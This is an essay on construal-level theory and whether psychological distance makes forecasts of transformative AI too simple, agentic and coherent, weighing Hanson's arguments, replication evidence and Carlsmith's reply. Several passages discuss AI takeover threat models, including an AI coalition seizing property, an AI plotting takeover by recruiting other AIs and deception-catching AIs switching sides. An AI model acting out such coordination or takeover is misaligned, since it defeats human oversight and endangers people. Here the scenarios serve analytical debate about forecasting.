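# Psychological distance and abstraction bias in forecasts of transformative AI

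## What construal-level theory says and how it was applied to AI forecasts

Construal-level theory (CLT) is a theory in social psychology about how distance affects the way people think. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about remote things, so they picture a distent event by its purpose and gist, and a close one by its means and details. The economist Robin Hanson applied the theory to thinking about the future in *Abstract/Distant Future Bias* (2008), a blog post written during his debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over how suddenly machine intelligence might arrive. Hanson and others have inferred that people imagine distant AI futures as simpler, more purposeful and more unified than those futures will turn out to be. This alleged error, which can be called abstraction bias, is to mistake the simplicity of one's picture of a distant event for a property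 of the event.

If the charge is right, it applies to much of what people write about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution or beyond. This writing includes threat models, which describe who or what could cause harm through AI, and by what steps; timelines, which forecast when a given AI capability will arrive, usually as a probability distribution; and scenario exercises, which are written stories, games or workshops that work through one or more possible futures in detail. Abstraction bias would affect these differently. It could put the wrong kind of adversary into a threat model or make a timeline too confident, but a scenario exercise might even help correct the bias, because it pushes participants to think in detail.

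### Distance and abstraction

Psychological distance is how remote something feels from oneself, here and now. *Climate Change From a Distance*, a paper on the theory's bearing on climate change, describes its four dimensions as when an event occurs, where, to whom, and whether it occurs at all. Psychologists call these temporal, spatial, social and likelihood distance. For most people, transformative AI is remote on several of these dimensions, because it lies in the future, strangers are building it somewhere else, and it might not happen. But something can be close on one dimension and distant on another. For example, a forecaster who expects transformative AI within two years sees it as close in time but may still feel far from the people building it.

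*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the supposed effect of distance with the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest is likely to think of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating a couple's love. The day before, the same guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. The guest's construal level, which is how abstractly the mind represents a thing, has shifted from high (purpose and gist) to low (means and detail).

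Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's *Temporal Construal* (2003), an early full statement of the theory, gives a rough test for telling the levels apart. Changing a high-level feature of an event changes its meaning a great deal, while changing a low-level feature has little effect. The wedding won't happen if the couple decide not to marry, but it still will if the guest switches hotels. For actions, the high level is why someone does something and the low level is how. A researcher may think of her day's work as advancing science or as entering data.

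Trope and Liberman trace this effect of distance to a sensible habit. People usually learn the details of a future event only as it approaches, and they can often put off their decisions until then, so it makes sense to start from general knowledge and general goals. Over time, people come to associate distance with abstraction. They may then keep thinking abstractly about a distant event even when they know exactly as much about it as about a near one.

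Because of this spillover, the abstraction that CLT describes could bias forecasts. The theory supports a criticism of AI forecasts only if distance makes people think more abstractly than their lack of knowledge already would. Thinking about the AI of 2060 in outline is not a mistake if nobody knows more than an outline.

Calderon and colleagues distinguish the direct effect of distance on abstraction from its downstream effects, the changes in predictions, judgements or choices that abstraction is supposed to cause. Trope and Liberman expect overconfidence to be one downstream effect. Incidental details often make people less confident in a prediction. For example, a student who remembers that the exam falls the morning after a party becomes less sure of a good mark. An abstract picture omits such details, so people may predict distant events with as much confidence as near ones, and sometimes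 more, although they usually know less about them. Critics of AI forecasts mostly complain about downstream effects like this one, and they usually assume that the direct effect exists.

### How psychologists measure abstraction

The most widely used measure is the Behavior Identification Form (BIF), a questionnaire that the psychologists Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. Respondents choose between an abstract and a concrete description of each of up to 25 everyday actions. For "locking a door", the abstract description is "securing the house" and the concrete one is "putting a key in the lock". A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose.

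Liberman and Trope used 19 of these items in a 1998 experiment with 32 people. Some imagined doing the actions tomorrow, and the others imagined doing them next year. The next-year group chose more of the abstract descriptions. Calderon and colleagues calculated an effect size of d = 0.92 from the published statistics.

The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. This puts results from different questionnaires on a common scale, as Lakens (2013) explains in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*. If BIF scores have a standard deviation of four items, d = 0.92 means that the next-year group chose the abstract description for between three and four more items, on average, than the tomorrow group. An effect of d = 0.08 would be a difference of about a third of an item.

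Lakens also describes a more intuitive way to read d, as the probability that a randomly chosen person from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the other. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

probability = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The conversion is only as good as those assumptions, and Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, found in simulations that it can go badly wrong with skewed scores or unequal spreads. As a rough guide it will do. At d = 0.92 the formula gives Φ(0.65), or about 74%: take one person at random from each group, and the one who imagined next year will have the more abstract score about three times in four. At d = 0.08 the figure is about 52%, which is hard to tell from a coin toss.

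Calderon and colleagues obtained the value 0.08 when they repeated the 1998 experiment as part of the Construal Level International Multilab Replication (CLIMR), which tested 11,775 people across all four kinds of distance.

Sample size may explain much of why an experiment gave 0.92 and its repetition 0.08. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect, and it grows with the number of participants and the size of the effect. A study of 32 people in two equal groups has only about a 28% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5. The difference it observes must exceed roughly d = 0.72, well above the true effect, to pass the usual test of statistical significance, which screens out results that chance alone would produce at least one time in twenty.

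Publication bias, which arises when journals publish positive results more often than null ones, can exaggerate an effect even when nobody has been dishonest. If only significant results are published, every published study of this size that supports the theory will report an effect above 0.72, even if the true effect is a tenth of that.

A registered report is a study whose question and methods pass peer review before data collection, and which the journal agrees in principle to publish whatever the results. The format seems to make a large difference. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison in which 56% of the main results in 71 registered reports were negative, compared with 4% in 152 ordinary articles from the same outlets. CLIMR was a registered report, but the 1998 experiment was done before the format existed.

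### Simpler, more agentic, more coherent

Trope and Liberman include a table of the features of a high-level construal, which is, among other things, abstract, simple, coherent, free of context and relevant to goals. The list may interest readers of AI forecasts because it could also describe a certain kind of story about the future. It leads to three separate claims about distant scenarios, any one of which could be true without the others.

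One effect of psychological distance is that scenarios look simpler, with fewer parts. An overly simple picture of an AI future might contain a single decisive system, a single quantity called intelligence that rises over time, and a single moment after which everything is different. It would leave out the many products, firms, regulators and half-working deployments that a detailed account would have to include.

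Another claim is that distant scenarios look more agentic, meaning that events in them seem to happen because somebody wants them to. People imagining a distant AI future would then attribute outcomes to the aims of a machine, a laboratory or a government, and overlook accident, neglect and market pressure, which can all produce results that nobody intended.

The remaining claim is that distant scenarios seem more coherent, with parts that fit together and lead to the same outcome. In AI forecasts, this would mean that the AI keeps the same aims throughout, its copies cooperate, and change arrives everywhere at about the same time. If this picture were wrong, we would expect AI systems to behave inconsistently from one task to the next, institutions to quarrel over them, and countries to respond to AI differently.

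All three features appear in a short passage from *Stuck In Throat* (2008), which Hanson wrote four days after his post on distant futures. He described what he took Yudkowsky to believe. In this view, an AI improves itself from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week. It can then take over the world if it wants to, after which "it will achieve whatever ends it has." The picture is simple because it involves only one system and one process. It is agentic because the outcome depends on what the AI wants, and coherent because nothing inside the AI works against its goals. Hanson mainly doubted the speed, but he also asked whether a single "smarts" parameter could sum up the capability of diverse AIs, which is a doubt about simplicity.

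The example is an opponent's summary of Yudkowsky's view and probably simplifies it. Yudkowsky had also argued for the view at length, on grounds such as an AI's ability to redesign its own mental architecture. The presence of these three features in a threat model is not evidence that psychological distance produced them.

### What the charge needs

For the charge of abstraction bias to succeed against AI forecasts, four things must be true.

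1. Distance raises abstraction. People represent a remote event more abstractly than a near one, even when they have the same information about both.
2. Abstraction produces the three features. A more abstract representation makes the event itself look simpler, more agentic and more coherent.
3. The effect survives expertise and deliberate argument, so that it still shapes the views of people who have studied AI for years and whose critics have picked over their reasoning.
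4. The real future is less simple, less agentic or less coherent than the picture.

Someone who gave each link in this chain a 70% chance, granting the links before it, would give the whole charge only a 24% chance. But even if a link failed, AI forecasts could still be wrong. People might picture the future too simply because they are in a hurry or like a good story, not because it is distant.

BIF experiments test whether distance raises abstraction. They are much less informative about whether abstraction produces the three features, because it is easy to mistake a property of a representation for a property of what it represents. "Civil war" is a tidy, abstract label for an untidy event, and people can use it without believing that the fighters are united. The same mistake is possible with agency. Both descriptions of locking a door include a person acting on purpose, so a respondent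 who prefers "securing the house" has picked a broader goal for that person rather than perceived an additional agent. To find out whether distant events seem more agentic, psychologists have to ask people what they expect of the events or what they think causes them.

The typical participant has much less expertise than the typical AI forecaster. In CLIMR, the median age was 20 and the median completion time was under eight minutes. A forecaster may spend months on a single model, publish it and answer objections. That work could erase a first impression formed at a distance. It could also entrench the impression, if the impression determines which models seem worth building. Psychologists could in principle find out which happens by testing AI forecasters on questions about AI.

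Whether the future will be messier than people picture it depends on how AI turns out, which experiments on human minds cannot show. People who pictured a single AI system taking over the world would be right if that happened, whatever habit of thought suggested it. They would be wrong if AI arrived as competing products with no common purpose, even if distance had no effect on how people think.

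## The charge that distant AI futures are pictured too simply

Hanson's argument begins with a review of construal-level theory that Liberman and Trope published in *Science* in 2008. In *Abstract/Distant Future Bias*, which Arjun Panickssery reprints in the collection *Our Thinking*, Hanson condensed the review into two lists. In near mode, Hanson's term for concrete thinking about close things, people think of here, now and us, of incidental details, of likely local events and of safe, feasible acts. In far mode, the term for abstract thinking about remote things, they think of there, then and them, of trends and general theories, of unlikely global events, of grand values, and of strangers whose characters never change. Each item on a list tends to bring the others to mind.

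### From two lists to a biased future

Hanson next claims that the items on each list mostly don't go together in reality. He spends only a clause on this, but it is easy to defend. Distance depends on where the observer stands, and every remote event is close to somebody. The people of 2060 will have their own here and now, full of traffic, quarrels and unreliable equipment. If we picture their world as tidier than ours merely because it is remote from us, the tidiness comes from our position. Hanson infers that this habit must distort how people think about distant futures. He thinks it also distorts their view of the present, because people in near mode fix on whatever is in front of them.

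Several of Hanson's predictions correspond to experiments in the review. He predicts overconfidence about the future, and students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected the experiment to take place later. He also predicts that people will neglect variation, and people who thought about a more distant event sorted objects into fewer, broader groups. People also explained behaviour in the distant future more by character than by circumstances, which could easily lead them to imagine opponents who always act from the same motives. Together, these habits would lead people to see history as a march towards a global conflict with "an alien united them", and to make rash plans for opposing it.

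Hanson thinks this picture leads people to overlook another possible future. Trillions of creatures not very different from us might live mostly at peace, busy with everyday pleasures. Their local cultures would vary enormously, and nobody would coordinate them.

In *The Future Seems Shiny* (2010), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson described how picturing the future too simply could lead people to expect a war with machines. He argued that people expect fewer kinds of houses, clothes, vehicles and creatures, with large differences between kinds and small ones within each. In far mode they also overlook inner conflict, so they assume each kind has consistent goals. A group with consistent goals and no factions would have little trouble coordinating, which makes an all-out war between two such groups easy to picture: "Of course robots will war with humans". A critic can therefore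 check whether a threat model's author explains how the AIs coordinate or just assumes that they do.

However, the chain has a gap. As with the label "civil war", someone can picture "the robots" without factions and still agree, if asked, that factions would exist.

*Far is Overconfident*, another of his posts, suggests how to close the gap. Minds are smaller than the world, so mental models usually leave a lot out. In far mode they leave out even more, and people don't notice. As support, Hanson cites experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand a mechanism better than they do. On this account, a forecaster can set her probabilities as though the robots had no factions without believing that they have none. That is a more plausible mistake for an intelligent person, and it is harder to spot because she will sincerely deny making it.

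### Many weak clues against one strong theory

In *We Add Near, Average Far* (2012), which *Our Thinking* also reprints, Hanson extended the charge from how people picture the future to how they weigh evidence about it. He started from research on how people judge bundles, such as a gift with several parts. People who assemble a bundle tend to add up the value of its parts, but people who receive it tend to average them, so a mildly good extra makes a very good gift look worse to them. Like the researchers he cites, Hanson connects adding with near mode and averaging with far mode.

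The same thing could happen with arguments. Suppose a case consists of one argument worth 8 points and three worth 2 points each. Adding the points gives 14, while averaging them gives 3.5, so someone who averages would rate the 8-point argument higher on its own. Something like adding is usually the correct way to combine evidence. Ten independent clues that each multiply the odds of a claim by 1.5 together multiply them by about 58, which is more than a single argument that multiplies them by ten.

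Hanson thinks futurism is probably the most far-mode subject. He therefore guesses that the futurists who get the most attention repeat one clear idea, while the most accurate ones use hundreds of clues, many of them weak. He compares this to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts who rely on many considerations forecast foreign policy better than experts who rely on one. His guess is reasonable, but the experiments on bundles did not test futurists, and the arithmetic works only if the clues are independent, since ten clues that all depend on one assumption count for little more than one.

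By 2019 Hanson was applying this preference directly to AI. In an interview with the research project AI Impacts, published as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that people in far mode trust simple theories and neglect messy details. For example, people feel sure they will have a happy marriage but unsure whether their present relationship will get through the next week, although a happy marriage requires most of its weeks to go well. He thought people similarly turn to a simple theory when asked about "AI in general", whereas a researcher who has spent twenty years on one problem knows the obstacles that remain.

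Most of the interview is about technology, though, which matters more for the charge. Hanson asks how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it arrives in a few large jumps. He points out that the most cited papers in a field receive a relatively small share of its citations. He also describes a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which even the biggest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. He says most of the value of human tools likewise comes from a great many specific ones. If intelligence is like this, it has perhaps 100,000 useful parts rather than ten, and nobody will suddenly find a few that provide most of its value.

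Hanson has a psychological explanation for why people expect a sudden leap. They take a mathematician like John von Neumann as their model of intelligence and, because his results were so elegant, assume that about five things made him better than other people. But the evidence on locomotives and citations would count against a sudden leap even if that explanation were wrong. Supporting the charge of abstraction bias requires such evidence about the world as well as psychology. How much the evidence proves depends on whether AI innovation resembles earlier innovation, which Yudkowsky disputed. Hanson gave the sudden scenario a probability above zero.

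### The dispute over "othering"

In 2023, as public alarm about AI grew, Hanson recast the charge in moral terms. In his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he accuses people worried about AI of "othering" AIs, which means marking them out as a group to treat with suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination. He attributes this to prejudice against metal minds and to a fear of change that ignorance makes worse.

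Hanson considers the most likely future to be a form of lawful capitalism, in which many organisations supply many AIs, and law and competition push them to make the AIs behave. The worst failures would resemble military coups, or managers stealing from a firm's owners. Hanson grants that a coalition of many AIs and their human allies might seize everyone else's property, and that most humans might die as a result. But he says any coalition that thinks it is strong enough might try this. For example, working adults could kill all the retired people and take their savings. In his view they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because those who start one such revolution may be the victims of the next. If he is right, the same deterrents could keep AIs peaceful even if they aren't kind.

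In 2008 Hanson blamed distance, and now he blames ignorance, which is different because people can be equally ignorant about something close. A few months later, in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he even suggested that closeness was to blame. He guessed that recent advances had made human-level AI seem "much more real" and set off an instinctive fear of strangers, so that many people now compared future AIs to invading aliens. Construal-level theory suggests the reverse. As AI comes to seem more likely, it should seem less distant, and people should picture it in more detail and as less unified.

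The two accounts can be reconciled. Hanson wrote in 2010 that strong emotions go with near mode, and that from far enough away even human extinction can seem like no big deal. Perhaps AI now seems likely enough to frighten people but still socially remote enough to look like a single bloc. But if people imagine an alien enemy whether AI seems remote or close, then their imagining one is very weak evidence about distance. Hanson has not dropped the charge, and in September 2026 he published a post called *Don't Other AIs*, which he began by asking the chatbot Grok 4.6 to summarise how humans usually "other" each other.

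The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructed the accusation as an argument in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. In his reconstruction, people who worry about AI fear future AIs far more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. The conclusion is that, since neither belief is true, the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

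Carlsmith replies that difference is sometimes a good reason for fear. If Bob differs from his neighbours because he likes to murder people, they are right to worry about him getting power. Carlsmith also does not think prejudice against metal minds explains the views of people like Yudkowsky, who would care about the welfare of a conscious machine and don't mind that it runs on silicon. The dispute therefore depends on whether the two beliefs about AIs are true.

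Hanson thinks simple pictures of distant AI futures are false, partly because designers and competition will shape AIs to think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into jobs humans now do. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument, because an AI can do a human job well without having human values, and laws may stop protecting humans once AIs hold most of the hard power.

Hanson also argues that future humans will be less like us than we suppose. He says human values have changed enormously, mostly through competition and accident rather than reflection, and will keep changing with or without AI. He concludes that anyone who fears strange values in AI should also fear them in their own descendants. Carlsmith accepts much of this for the sake of argument, but concludes that if the values of future people will horrify us even after careful reflection, we have a reason to control the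 future more rather than to fear AI less.

Hanson answers by asking whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to impose their values on us. Carlsmith says this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. Creatures who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented their existence. He would ask instead whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad. Still, Carlsmith admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with controlling the values of those who come after us, and he credits Hanson with noticing the problem.

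A commenter on the essay pointed out that this reconstruction omits Hanson's doubt that AIs will form one coalition, which is separate from his doubt that they will be hostile. The commenter compared AIs to clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but never do because they don't regard themselves as a side. If AIs are similar, it is a mistake to treat many copies of a model as one agent. An AI plotting a takeover would risk exposure each time it told another AI about the plan. An AI that humans had trained to catch deception would have no special reason to switch sides, since it need not see the conflict as AIs against humans.

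This part of Hanson's case most resembles his 2008 argument about a united "them", and also bears on Carlsmith's worry about hard power. AIs could hold most of the world's power and still be unable to use it against humans as a group, just as clever people can't. Another commenter replied that the argument assumes many of the AIs are reliably on our side. Without that, AIs might form no coalition at all, and the outcome for us could still be much the same as if they had. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since people can lose everything in a war between armies that hate each other. So a threat model that wrongly assumes unity may still be right about the amount of harm, even if it is wrong about how the harm happens. There are also theoretical reasons to expect AI agents to act together that don't depend on how anyone pictures them.

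### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

In 2008 Hanson said that bias should only give us pause about the simple picture; he doesn't claim that it makes the picture false. In *The Future Seems Shiny*, he listed the shiny, unified features of imagined futures and granted that all of them might come true. He asked readers only to consider that they might expect these features because "your mind was just built to expect such things".

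He needs this concession to avoid the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but benzene does have a ring structure, and chemists believe this because of later evidence.

Origins can still matter when the origin is the only reason for holding a belief. Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument. It has to show that a certain process produced the belief, that the process would probably have produced it whether or not it was true, and that the believer has no other good grounds for it. Bayes' rule shows how much such an argument can achieve:

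new odds = old odds × (chance of the picture coming to mind if it is true ÷ chance of it coming to mind if it is false).

Suppose a woman's other evidence gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AIs will act as a single bloc. She finds the bloc very easy to imagine, and she assumes this is four times as likely if the bloc is coming as if it isn't. That likelihood ratio of four raises her odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. Then she learns that distance would have made the bloc just as easy to imagine in either case. The ratio falls to one, and she should go back to 20%. If she would find the bloc easy to imagine 90% of the time when it is coming and 60% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 1.5, and she should settle at about 27%.

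Debunking removes a bad reason for her estimate but doesn't change the other evidence, so she should not lower the estimate to zero, and she has gained no evidence for Hanson's peaceful variety. If she had instead reached 50% through a chain of arguments, learning about the effect of distance should not change her estimate, unless distance had also distorted her judgement of those arguments.

The objection is therefore much stronger against someone who expects a robot war because it feels natural than against someone who has published reasons. Hanson thinks the published reasons are weak. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he says the main argument for doom is only that a sudden breakthrough in ability, together with a sudden turn to murder, is logically possible. If he is right, showing that the arguments are weak is enough to defeat them, and blaming psychological distance wouldn't refute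 them if they were strong. The psychology matters mostly when the arguments are hard to judge and a forecaster has to rely on what seems plausible.

A critic who says that distant AI futures are pictured too simply also has to show that distance is the cause. *The Future Seems Shiny* explains the look of imagined futures by association. It argues that distant objects look bluer, so people picture the future as blue, and then as cold. The post *The future where are the colors and the sports* also uses construal-level theory to explain why imagined futures look dark and sleek, but it first gives a simpler reason, that people associate technology with metal and space travel with black and blue. Those associations would make the future look shiny at any distance. Similarly, people may expect a war with robots because they have seen many films about one.

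### One syndrome or many separate findings

*Near-Far Summary*, a later post by Hanson, interprets the research as showing that any near feature of a thing makes people think of its other near features, and any far feature makes them think of its other far ones. This is a much stronger claim than that distance affects several things. The typical experiment he quotes varies one kind of distance and measures one outcome, such as confidence or the number of groups into which people sort objects. Ten such experiments would connect ten outcomes to distance, but they would not test any of the 45 possible pairs among those outcomes.

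We also can't infer how two outcomes correlate with each other from how each correlates with distance. If each has a correlation of 0.5 with distance, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The people who become more confident with distance might be the ones who don't become more inclined to see unity. Hanson needs a common cause to treat the separate findings as a syndrome, and the theory provides one by claiming that distance makes thought more abstract and that abstraction produces the other effects. The whole list therefore depends on the direct effect of distance. In a discussion on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, an early reader asked what the distinction between near and far was for if far thoughts were simply those that reality constrains less. The reply was that "the impressive psych lit" showed that the distinction was real. If that literature is unreliable,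 the scheme has little other support.

Joining so many findings also makes the scheme too flexible. Hanson associates far mode with happiness and says people expect their descendants to be more moral, but he also says far mode makes people expect uncompromising war. He says people in far mode expect trends to continue with few deviations, but also that they readily believe theories that long trends will break, such as the theory that natural resources will soon run out. Each of these claims may be true of some people some of the time, but a critic who can choose among them after reading a forecast will almost always find far mode in it.

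### Optimists and Hanson's own forecasts

The charge applies to optimists as well as pessimists, so anyone who discounts distant catastrophes on these grounds should discount distant utopias too. A future in which AI ends disease and poverty and everyone agrees how to share the proceeds is as simple and coherent as one in which AI kills everybody. The utopian future also fits Hanson's remark that far mode is happy, and it ignores the difficulty of coordination, which Hanson thinks far mode especially hides.

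Hanson's own forecasts have some of the features he warns about. His neglected future contains a great deal of variety, to its credit, but "mostly getting along peacefully" is a hopeful generalisation about trillions of strangers. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* relies on economic theory, which he says mostly assumes abstract agents who always make the best possible move, and at one point it divides the whole world into AIs, the people who own AI and its inputs, and everybody else. In *AI is Acceleration* he bases a confident default forecast on very broad historical trends: descendants have always grown more capable than their ancestors, eventually become able to win most conflicts with them, and changed their values whether or not the ancestors approved. In the 2019 interview he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and progress since then has made that look far too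 slow.

None of this refutes him, for the same reason that the charge of far-mode thinking doesn't refute Yudkowsky. Broad trends can be good evidence, and simple economic models often work. But the far-mode label does little to settle their dispute, because both men argued about the distant future from general principles and disagreed about which principles to trust.

Hanson's 2009 post *Disagreement Is Near-Far Bias*, also in *Our Thinking*, raises a further difficulty. Hanson says there that people attribute their own conclusions to evidence and arguments, but other people's to fixed traits such as interests and biases. Saying that AI pessimists believe what they do because they are in far mode likewise attributes their view to a bias. The following year he reported four studies that suggested a different view of disagreement: people who thought concretely took more account of a stranger's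 opinion, while people who thought abstractly relied on their own ideology. But in 2009 he had written that construal-level theory "explains most biases I know and care about", and he later advised futurists not to depend on a single strong idea of that sort.

He has at times doubted his own abstract thinking. In *Doubting My Far Mind* (2010), he concluded that he could not trust it to tell him what he really wanted. He decided to write academic papers when he felt insecure, as successful people in his position did, and to keep thinking about big, distant topics, which he enjoyed, when he felt comfortable.

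## The defence of abstraction as a sound response to distance

Trope and Liberman see abstract thinking about remote events as useful rather than as a flaw. Hanson used their research to explain mistakes about the future, but they wanted to explain how people manage to think about remote things at all. They argue in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010) that people directly experience only the here and now. To plan next year's work or guess what a stranger wants, people need a mental picture that will still fit the situation when they reach it, and an abstract picture is more likely to fit.

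### Why general features last longer

Someone who plans to get in touch with a friend next month can think about the goal of contacting the friend or the means, such as sending an email. From a month away, the goal is more useful to keep in mind, because it will probably stay the same, while an internet outage might rule out the email. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of asking someone to "play a CD", which works only where people have CDs. A request to "play some music" works almost anywhere, since a guitar will do.

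Trope and Liberman apply the argument to every kind of distance. For example, more people use communication devices than use mobile phones, so the broader category is better for thinking about strangers. To recognise a chair from across a room, we have to ignore its shadow and rely on its overall shape. Ledgerwood, Trope and Liberman (2010) similarly argue that it helps if our likes and dislikes respond to context when a thing is close and stay consistent when it is remote.

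Trope and Liberman cite an experiment by Fujita and colleagues against the objection that people just put less effort into remote questions. The experiment showed people strong or weak arguments from a wildlife organisation, either about the orcas in Puget Sound or about a single orca called Simon. The strength of the arguments made more difference to people's attitudes about orcas in general when the matter lay further in the future, but more difference to their attitudes about Simon when it was close. Putting less effort into remote questions could explain the result for Simon, but not the one for orcas in general.

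People may even do some tasks better at a distance. Soderberg and colleagues describe a study in which some people thought they had a 95% chance of taking a test, and others a 5% chance. The test involved recognising objects from fragments of pictures. The 5% group did better on the practice items, which require seeing the whole. But according to Trope and Liberman, distance makes people worse at tasks such as spotting a missing detail.

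### How quickly details go out of date

An invented example shows how much the horizon matters. Suppose that a specific detail of the present situation survives each year with probability 0.8, and a general feature with probability 0.98. The detail might be which company sells the most popular chatbot, and the general feature might be that companies compete to sell them. If these probabilities stay the same from year to year, then

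chance of surviving n years = (chance of surviving one year)ⁿ.

| Years ahead | Specific detail | General feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 34 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |

Combining details makes the contrast much larger. A picture built from five independent details of this kind has a 33% chance of being entirely right after one year, and about one chance in 70,000 after ten. A picture built from five general features has a 36% chance after ten years.

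How much detail a planner should use also depends on how much she would lose by being wrong. If she gains as much from a correct detail as she loses from a wrong one, she should use anything that is more likely than not to stay true. In the example, she could use the detail for three years and the general feature for 34. If she loses three times as much from a mistake as she gains from a correct guess, she needs a 75% chance, and the limits fall to one year and 14 years. In both cases, she should use less detail the further ahead she plans.

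In practice, nobody knows the survival rates. If the general feature survived each year with probability 0.9, its chance of lasting ten years would be 35% rather than 82%. A forecaster who has watched a field for only three years would struggle to tell which rate is correct, because the feature would probably have survived those three years at either rate.

The example justifies leaving out a detail because it may change, which is different from leaving it out because the event is far away. Trope and Liberman accept that people also leave out details because of distance alone. They predict that students will ignore the quality of the room for a distant guest lecture even if they know which room it is and are quite certain that it won't change. Invariance gives the students no reason to ignore a detail that they expect to stay the same.

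In their 2003 article, Trope and Liberman thought people could counteract the habit of thinking abstractly about distant events and concretely about near ones, since practice talks and mock exams make them deal with details early. They also thought this habit leads people to neglect general information when an event is near. So whether distance improves a forecast depends on which kind of information the forecaster needs and would otherwise neglect.

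### Trends and averages

Some experiments suggest that distance helps people attend to general information. In 2006 Henderson and colleagues showed students at New York University a series of graphs covering 1999 to 2004, on subjects such as the average number of photocopies per student. Some students believed the figures came from the university's Manhattan campus, and others believed they came from its Florence campus. Every graph had an upward or downward trend, but the final year went against it. The students then estimated how likely 2005 was to follow the trend rather than the latest deviation. Trope and Liberman report that students who thought the figures came from Florence relied more on the trend, but they don't give the size of the effect.

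Whether it is wise to follow the trend depends on how long deviations from it last. If a deviation halves each year, about a thousandth of it remains after ten years, so a forecaster looking that far ahead can safely ignore it. If the deviation marks a permanent change, it will matter as much in ten years as it does now.

Henderson and colleagues, however, varied the place, and a deviation from a trend doesn't fade faster because it happened farther away. Unless the students knew something relevant about photocopying in Manhattan, they should have made the same forecast for the Manhattan and Florence campuses. The experiment therefore suggests that distance draws attention to trends, but not that it makes forecasts more accurate. Trope and Liberman acknowledge in a footnote that research on their theory compares predictions about remote events with predictions about near ones, while much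 other research on prediction compares forecasts with outcomes.

Ledgerwood, Wakslak and Wang (2010), in *Differential information use for near and distant decisions*, asked when people trust an average and when they trust one person's experience. In one study, 66 students at New York University imagined choosing a sleeping pill either the next day or a year later. Research had found one pill effective for 85% of people and the other for 70%, but an acquaintance who had tried both said only the less effective one had worked for her. Overall, the students preferred the acquaintance's pill, but less strongly when the choice was a year away. A study of 48 students at the University of California, Davis, who imagined choosing a migraine medicine for next week or next year, gave a similar result.

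Another 59 students at Davis imagined buying a toaster online in a week or in a year. One toaster had an average of 4.5 stars from 204 customers, but the first review was bad. The other had an average of 2.5 stars, but the first review was good. This time, distance changed the students' ratings of both toasters. When the purchase was a year away, they liked the toaster with the better average more and the other one less. They would pay $5.73 more for the toaster with the better average if they were buying in a week, and $10.79 more if they were buying in a year.

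These studies support the defence better than the graphs do, because distance seems to have led people to rely more on the stronger evidence. The first review is presumably one of the 204 already in the average, so giving it extra weight counts it twice. Buying the toaster next week rather than next year also doesn't make the first review a better guide to it, so any bias here was in the students who were thinking about next week.

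The samples were small, though, and the choices were imaginary. In the two medicine studies, the fall in ratings of the acquaintance's choice was roughly d = 0.5 and d = 0.6, assuming groups of equal size. With so few participants, smaller differences would not have passed the usual test of significance. When the choice was a year away, students in those studies mainly gave less weight to the acquaintance, and did not clearly give more to the statistics. Soderberg and colleagues point out that construal-level theory doesn't specify whether distance adds weight to general information, reduces the weight of details, or both. A forecaster thinking about the distant future may therefore ignore anecdotes without paying any more attention to the trend.

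The studies by Ledgerwood and colleagues seem to have no published replication, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the one by Henderson and colleagues. Calderon and colleagues repeated neither, because their four tests measured the direct effect of distance on abstraction. Psychologists still dispute that effect. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood found d = 0.28 among 485 students, compared with 0.08 in CLIMR.

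The invariance argument concerns how people should plan rather than how they actually think, so it would hold even if distance turned out to have almost no effect on abstraction. In that case, people might be including too many details of the present in their pictures of the distant future, which is nearly the opposite of Hanson's complaint.

### The outside view

Forecasters who take the outside view deliberately ignore most details of a case and predict from the record of similar cases, while those who take the inside view predict from the details of the case itself. The outside view can allow for details that the forecaster never identifies, because they are reflected in the outcomes of the similar cases. For example, someone planning a kitchen renovation could add up the time for each job, or she could find out how long her neighbours' renovations took. Her neighbours' totals include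 delays from late deliveries and sick plumbers, which she might not think to put in her plan.

It can also correct a plan that looks thorough. Trope and Liberman cite research that attributes the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, to oversimplified pictures of those tasks. A plan for a kitchen may list forty jobs and still be oversimplified, because it leaves out what could go wrong between them.

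Ledgerwood and colleagues connect their results to base rates, the frequencies of an outcome across a whole group of cases. People often neglect a base rate when they have a vivid fact about an individual, and even trained professionals often prefer their own experience of cases to statistical predictions, which are more accurate. Ledgerwood and colleagues suspect that thinking abstractly reduces this neglect. If so, distance might make people more willing to take the outside view.

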